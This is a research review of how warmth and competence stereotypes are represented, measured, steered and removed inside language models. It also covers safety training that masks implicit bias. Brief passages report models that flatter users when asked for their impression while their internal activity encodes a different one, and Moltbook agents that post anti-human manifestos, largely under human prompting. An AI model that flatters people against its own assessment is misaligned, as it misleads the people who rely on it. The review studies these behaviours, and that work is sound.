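It is also unclear whose views the posts express. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the people who run Moltbook's agents write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the anti-human manifestos that attracted public attention came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. Ten prolific agents wrote 14% of the generalisations, and overall the generalisations were as concentrated as if about 250 agents had each written an equal number. The study is useful evidence of what Moltbook's readers would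 see about humans, but it cannot show what language models would write about humans without such files or prompting.

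## Finding and changing warmth and competence inside models

Companies train chatbots to describe every group politely, but a chatbot can still treat groups differently. Researchers therefore also study the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They have found patterns in these numbers that match warmth and competence, and changing the numbers can make a model's text warmer or colder. It is less clear how much these patterns affect a model's decisions about people, or whether removing them makes the model fairer.

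### Why polite answers are not enough

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that safety training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without safety training. They asked explicit questions, such as whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver", and set indirect tasks in which it had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

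| Version of Llama 3 70B | Stereotyped answers to explicit questions | Stereotyped answers on indirect tasks (50% = no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 50% | 64% |
| With it | 8% | 91% |

The training seems to have made the hidden bias worse, but the indirect task may partly measure associations with the colour black rather than with Black people. The trained model scored 91% on the task, and almost the same, 94%, when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours. Its score fell to 38.5% when the researchers used typically Black and White first names instead.

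Sun and colleagues found that the aligned version of Llama 3 8B represented the words "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the unaligned version represented both the colour and the racial meanings. They suggest that the aligned model's safeguards did not activate because it had not represented the question as being about race. Researchers could not have found this possible cause from the model's answers alone.

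### Names on the two axes

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer represents every word as a list of numbers called a contextual embedding. Unlike the word embeddings in older text studies, these lists depend on the sentence, so "cold" has different numbers in "a cold man" and "a cold drink".

Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, used contextual embeddings to draw up "bias profiles" of 12 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. They took seed words from the stereotype dictionaries and had a model write up to five sentences for each, without names or gendered pronouns. They built warmth and competence axes from the embeddings of the seed words in these sentences, as Fraser and colleagues had done with static word embeddings. They then measured where 100 women's and 100 men's names fell on these axes, using neutral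 sentences such as "This is Mary".

The researchers tested the axes by using them to sort other dictionary words into high and low. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 83% for warmth and from 67% to 84% for competence, except for one small model that scored 33% on competence and improved to 71% with a different cut-off. About two-thirds of the warmth words were cold and about two-thirds of the competence words were competent, so the weakest models were no more accurate than always choosing the more common answer.

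Women's names were significantly warmer than men's in all 12 models, and men's names were significantly more competent in ten. A finer breakdown linked women's names with morality in 11 models and sociability in ten, and men's names with ability in nine and assertiveness in seven. Nine female and nine male words, such as "sister" and "uncle", gave weaker results, mostly in the same directions. In the newer models, words for transgender and nonbinary people were less warm than the average for these gendered words, but there were only five such words and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

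The scores are relative, so a profile can show that "James" is less warm than "Mary" but not that "James" is cold. Names also differ in age, fame and social class. Schuster and colleagues accept that a profile cannot replace tests of what a model does in a particular task. One advantage over a questionnaire is that a model cannot have memorised the answers.

### Turning choices into scores

In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) questioned a model and also searched its internals. They used 98 social groups, mostly from earlier surveys based on the Stereotype Content Model. They showed the model two groups at a time and asked which was warmer or which was more competent, rather than asking for ratings. They repeated the comparisons and presented the groups in both orders.

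To turn the choices into scores, they used a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It gives each group a utility, meaning its position on the dimension, and a spread, meaning how much its apparent position varies from one judgement to the next. The probability of choosing group A over group B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((utility of A − utility of B) ÷ √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

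Here Φ uses the bell-shaped normal curve to convert the result into a probability. Suppose nurses have a warmth utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while librarians have a utility of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The difference in utility is 0.8, and the square root of 0.6² + 0.8² is 1. Φ(0.8 / 1) is 0.79, so the model should choose nurses as the warmer group 79% of the time. If the two utilities were equal, it would choose each group half the time. A computer finds the utilities and spreads that best fit all the choices.

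Wu and colleagues held out some pairs and checked whether the utilities predicted which group the model preferred in each. They ran the test with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included an instruction to reason first.

| Model | Competence, plain prompt | Competence, with reasoning | Warmth, plain prompt | Warmth, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 75% | 88% | 69% | 84% |
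| DeepSeek-67B | 87% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 90% | 79% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 98% | 94% | 95% |

High accuracy means that a model's choices fit a single ranking. If the model ranks nurses above librarians and librarians above lawyers, it also tends to rank nurses above lawyers. But any consistent ranking would give high accuracy, including one unlike any human ranking.

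The models also agreed with one another. With the reasoning prompt, five models' rankings had an average correlation of .92 for warmth and .97 for competence. As with the ratings of Chinese regions, part of this agreement may come from similar training text, which could include the published surveys of these groups.

The main advantage of comparisons is that they separate groups that tie when rated directly. When the researchers used StereoMap's direct ratings, over a third of the groups received the same warmth score. The researchers also cite the wider spread of their own scores, but this is weaker evidence because their method fixes the standard deviation at 1.

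The researchers then sorted the groups into four clusters, a number they had chosen in advance. Doctors and teachers were in the warm and competent cluster, CEOs and lawyers in the competent but cold one, housekeepers and Southerners in the warm but incompetent one, and criminals and goths in the one low on both. The researchers also asked the model about emotions. Admiration, envy, pity and contempt each peaked in the cluster that the theory predicts.

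### Reading the scores from attention heads

Wu and colleagues then looked for these scores inside Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt that named a group and briefly described the dimension, then recorded the output of every head. For each head, they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's output, with the weights chosen to best predict the groups' utilities.

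Predictions from the best heads correlated with the utilities at .83 for warmth and .90 for competence. The top 1% of heads averaged .73 and .79, and most of the strong ones were in the upper-middle layers. These correlations may be too high. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 heads, so the best will score well partly by luck. Each head also outputs 128 numbers, more than the 98 groups the probe had to fit, and the paper does not report testing the probes on groups left out of training.

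A separate test used descriptive words instead of groups. For each dimension, the researchers compared the 20 best heads' predictions for the 25 highest and 25 lowest words on a published list. For groups, they compared the top ten with the bottom ten.

| Dimension | Gap between high and low groups | Gap between high and low words |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | .087 | .081 |
| Competence | .125 | .038 |

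The warmth probes separated words about as well as groups, which suggests that they had learned something general about warmth. For the competence probes, the gap was more than two-thirds smaller for words than for groups. Wu and colleagues suggest that a group's status and competence often appear together in text, so a model can learn how competent a group seems from facts about its jobs and class. If so, these probes may partly measure status, which is also hard to separate from competence in human surveys.

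### Shifting the heads

A probe's weights also define a direction in which a head's output can move. To steer the model, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the weights to the output while the model was writing:

New output = old output + (strength × probe weights)

When warmth was steered at a strength of −50, a CEO who met a stranger in the street was guarded. At +50, the CEO was friendly and offered help. Steering competence changed an intern's research talk from hesitant to confident.

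Only warmth was tested numerically. The model wrote reviews of professors, and an existing classifier scored how communal their language was, meaning how much it stressed warmth and care for others.

| Professor in the review | Strength −30 | No steering | Strength +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 36 | 61 | 91 |
| White woman | 42 | 62 | 92 |
| Black man | 43 | 63 | 77 |
| Black woman | 39 | 58 | 84 |
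| Hispanic man | 57 | 49 | 86 |
| Hispanic woman | 31 | 56 | 82 |
| Asian man | 34 | 61 | 92 |
| Asian woman | 42 | 52 | 88 |
| Average | 40 | 58 | 87 |

The average moved as intended in both directions, though reviews of Hispanic men became more communal when the researchers steered towards coldness. Steering towards warmth raised the average but did not make the reviews more equal between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 14 points without steering and 15 points at +30, and Black men went from the highest score to the lowest.

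### The impression a prompt makes

Models may also respond to signs of warmth and competence in the people who use them. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied this in three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They prompted each model to write messages as if from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "vicious and lethargic", which produced about 275,000 messages per model. Four people compared pairs of messages, and their judgments usually matched the intended traits.

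Deas and McKeown then checked whether each model could identify the traits when asked, and whether probes could read them from its internal activity. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "What is your impression of me?" | 48–52% | 52–57% |
| Asking for an impression of a text's author | 62–81% | 60–65% |
| Probes | 80–90% | 75–85% |

When asked directly about the user, the models nearly always gave a flattering answer, so their accuracy was close to chance. The probes did much better, but they had the advantage of training on many labelled messages. The comparison shows that the information is present in the model, but it doesn't establish that the model is hiding an opinion.

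The researchers next applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Messages that scored higher for warmth or competence received answers that a larger model rated more highly. The odds of a higher rating were 1.6 to 2.9 times as great at the top of the warmth scale as at the bottom, and 1.4 to 2.5 times as great for competence. Replies to messages that seemed competent also contained 50% to 70% fewer hedging terms. Warmth had no consistent link with hedging.

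These are correlations, and the researchers controlled only for the length of the message and the reply. A vague question may score low for competence and also be harder to answer well, regardless of how competent the user seems. Polite wording such as "I was wondering if you could" was common in the warm messages, so a warmth probe may largely detect politeness.

The researchers also compared texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with matched texts in the English typical of White Americans. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes rated the African American Language versions as significantly less competent and slightly but significantly less warm. Differences in topic are unlikely to explain this because the texts were matched. If a model's impressions affect the quality of its answers, some users would get worse help because of how they write, but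 the study did not test the full path from dialect to answer quality.

### Removing both dimensions at once

Most early attempts to remove bias from language models dealt with one kind of bias at a time. To remove gender bias, for instance, researchers listed pairs such as "man" and "woman" and removed the difference between them. They then needed new lists for race or age. In 2022, two teams proposed removing warmth and competence instead, since stereotypes of many groups involve both.

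Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, worked with word embeddings. They used 15 pairs of opposites for each dimension, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", to find the directions that separate high from low. In the simplest version of the method, the computer then removes each word's position along such a direction:

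New embedding = old embedding − (position along the direction × direction)

Suppose the warmth direction is (1, 0) and the embedding of "nurse" is (0.6, 0.3). Its warmth component is 0.6, and removing this component leaves (0, 0.3). "Lawyer", at (−0.4, 0.5), becomes (0, 0.5), so the two words no longer differ in warmth. The most effective version of the method removed more from some words than from others, to preserve differences that are part of a word's definition.

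To measure bias, the researchers ranked professions by closeness to male words and again by closeness to female words, then correlated the two rankings. They did the same for race and age. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Bias | Before | After removing warmth and competence | After removing that group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | .83 | .97 | .99 |
| Race | .69 | .96 | .99 |
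| Age | .30 | .95 | .96 |

One procedure did nearly as well as three separate ones. On a second test, based on analogies, it improved the score for race but worsened those for gender and age, though Omrani and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on that test. The procedure also made the embeddings less useful. Scores on two standard analogy tests fell from .39 to .29 and from .45 to .34, and the embeddings captured word similarity less accurately. Removing gender, race and age together made them even less useful.

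Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, applied the idea to BERT by training it further. They aimed to make people's names unrelated to 32 common words for each end of the warmth and competence dimensions, while keeping the model's other representations close to the originals. They gave the second goal four times the weight of the first. The method still needed names for each group, but no list of the stereotypes about it. The researchers tested it on names they had not used in training.

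| Association | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|
| White names with warmth, Black names with coldness | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| White names with competence, Black names with incompetence | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| White men's names with warmth, Mexican American women's with coldness | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| White men's names with competence, Mexican American women's with incompetence | 0.51 | −0.04 |

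BERT's scores fell by 0.1 to 2.2 points on three of five language tasks and rose on the other two. Ungless and colleagues attribute the rises partly to the reduction in bias. The larger rise, from 32% to 42%, is poor evidence for that, because both scores are below the 50% that guessing would give.

The harm to the model may also be greater than these tasks could show. To remove gender bias from a larger version of BERT, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Elephant in the Room*, used the older method that Ungless and colleagues had adapted. The model's score for preferring sensible sentences to nonsense fell from over 80 to about 71 out of 100. For example, it might complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "fish". The score barely changed on sentences about gender, so a test limited to gender would have missed the damage. Adding a rule that protected neutral words, such as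 names of occupations, raised the overall score to 79.

In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) extended their earlier method to language models. They report that it performed about as well as group-specific methods on several tests of bias. Guo and colleagues suggest that it works across groups because words such as "nurse" and "programmer" are part of the stereotypes of several groups, so moving them on warmth and competence weakens many associations together. All these results come from word embeddings or from models much smaller than today's chatbots.

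### Whether a model uses what a probe reads

A probe can find information that a model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from an earlier step of processing. A probe can also succeed by memorising particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check for this, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as well.

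Neither check shows what drives a model's answers. To find that out, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into smaller features and switched off different sets of them in Gemma 2 9B. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Switching off features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. A good probe can therefore depend heavily on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

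Deas and McKeown did not change the impressions they measured, so their study cannot show that those impressions affect the answers. SCoUT's steering is stronger evidence, since shifting the heads did change the text. But a large shift can change a model's writing even if ordinary differences between groups in those heads have little effect. The paper also reports no comparison with an equally large shift in randomly chosen heads.

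*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) suggests a more direct test. The researchers shifted a model's internal gender or race direction in small steps and checked whether its decisions changed. The same could be done with warmth. If a model recommended fewer candidates when only the warmth direction was shifted, that would be good evidence that perceived warmth affects its choices. Researchers would still need to check what the direction represents, because the race direction in this study came from texts in two varieties of English and may represent dialect as much as race.

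### Side effects of steering

In *Dialz* (2025), steering made a small model's answers about gender, race and religion less stereotyped than a prompt asking for fairness did. However, steering a model to change one behavior often changes others, which *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls entanglement.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet using 29 features that seemed related to social bias or politics. Turning up a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Two features for neutrality and balance reduced bias in all nine categories tested. Steering any feature strongly made the model worse at general knowledge questions, though mild steering did little harm.

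*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in models with only basic training, as intended. In models with further training, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, so a lower average stereotype score could mean only that the model had become worse at answering. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), which adjusted the warmth of a chatbot's own replies, also found that steering sometimes made them less coherent or less focused on the task.

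When researchers steer warmth, they can check whether competence changes too. It could, because the two axes are not fully separate in embeddings, and people who see one group as warmer often see it as less competent. SCoUT's numerical test measured only communal language, so it cannot show whether the warmer professors also seemed less competent.

### Stereotypes that equal scores leave behind

Even if steering or retraining made a model rate two groups equally on warmth and competence, other stereotypes could remain. In Schuster and colleagues' profiles, six models linked men's names with higher status, and six linked them with more traditional politics. A model could rate Jewish and Christian characters equally on both dimensions and still write more of the Jewish characters as bankers.

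Some evidence suggests that removing warmth and competence also weakens more specific stereotypes. Ungless and colleagues measured associations between Mexican American women's names and words such as "sexy" and "feisty", which they had not used in training. The effect across these and the matching associations for White men fell from 0.50 to 0.08. But they measured it inside the model, and they acknowledge that such measures do not always match a model's behaviour.

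Removing information may also be the wrong approach in some cases, because a model that cannot represent a group or its stereotype may be unable to recognise when an answer is prejudiced. Sun and colleagues instead added information about race, replacing Llama 3 8B's representations of "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race. Stereotyped answers on the indirect task fell from 97% to 71%, and the change worked best in the early layers. Part of the fall may have come from turning a question about colours into one about people, and 71% is still far from the unbiased 50%.
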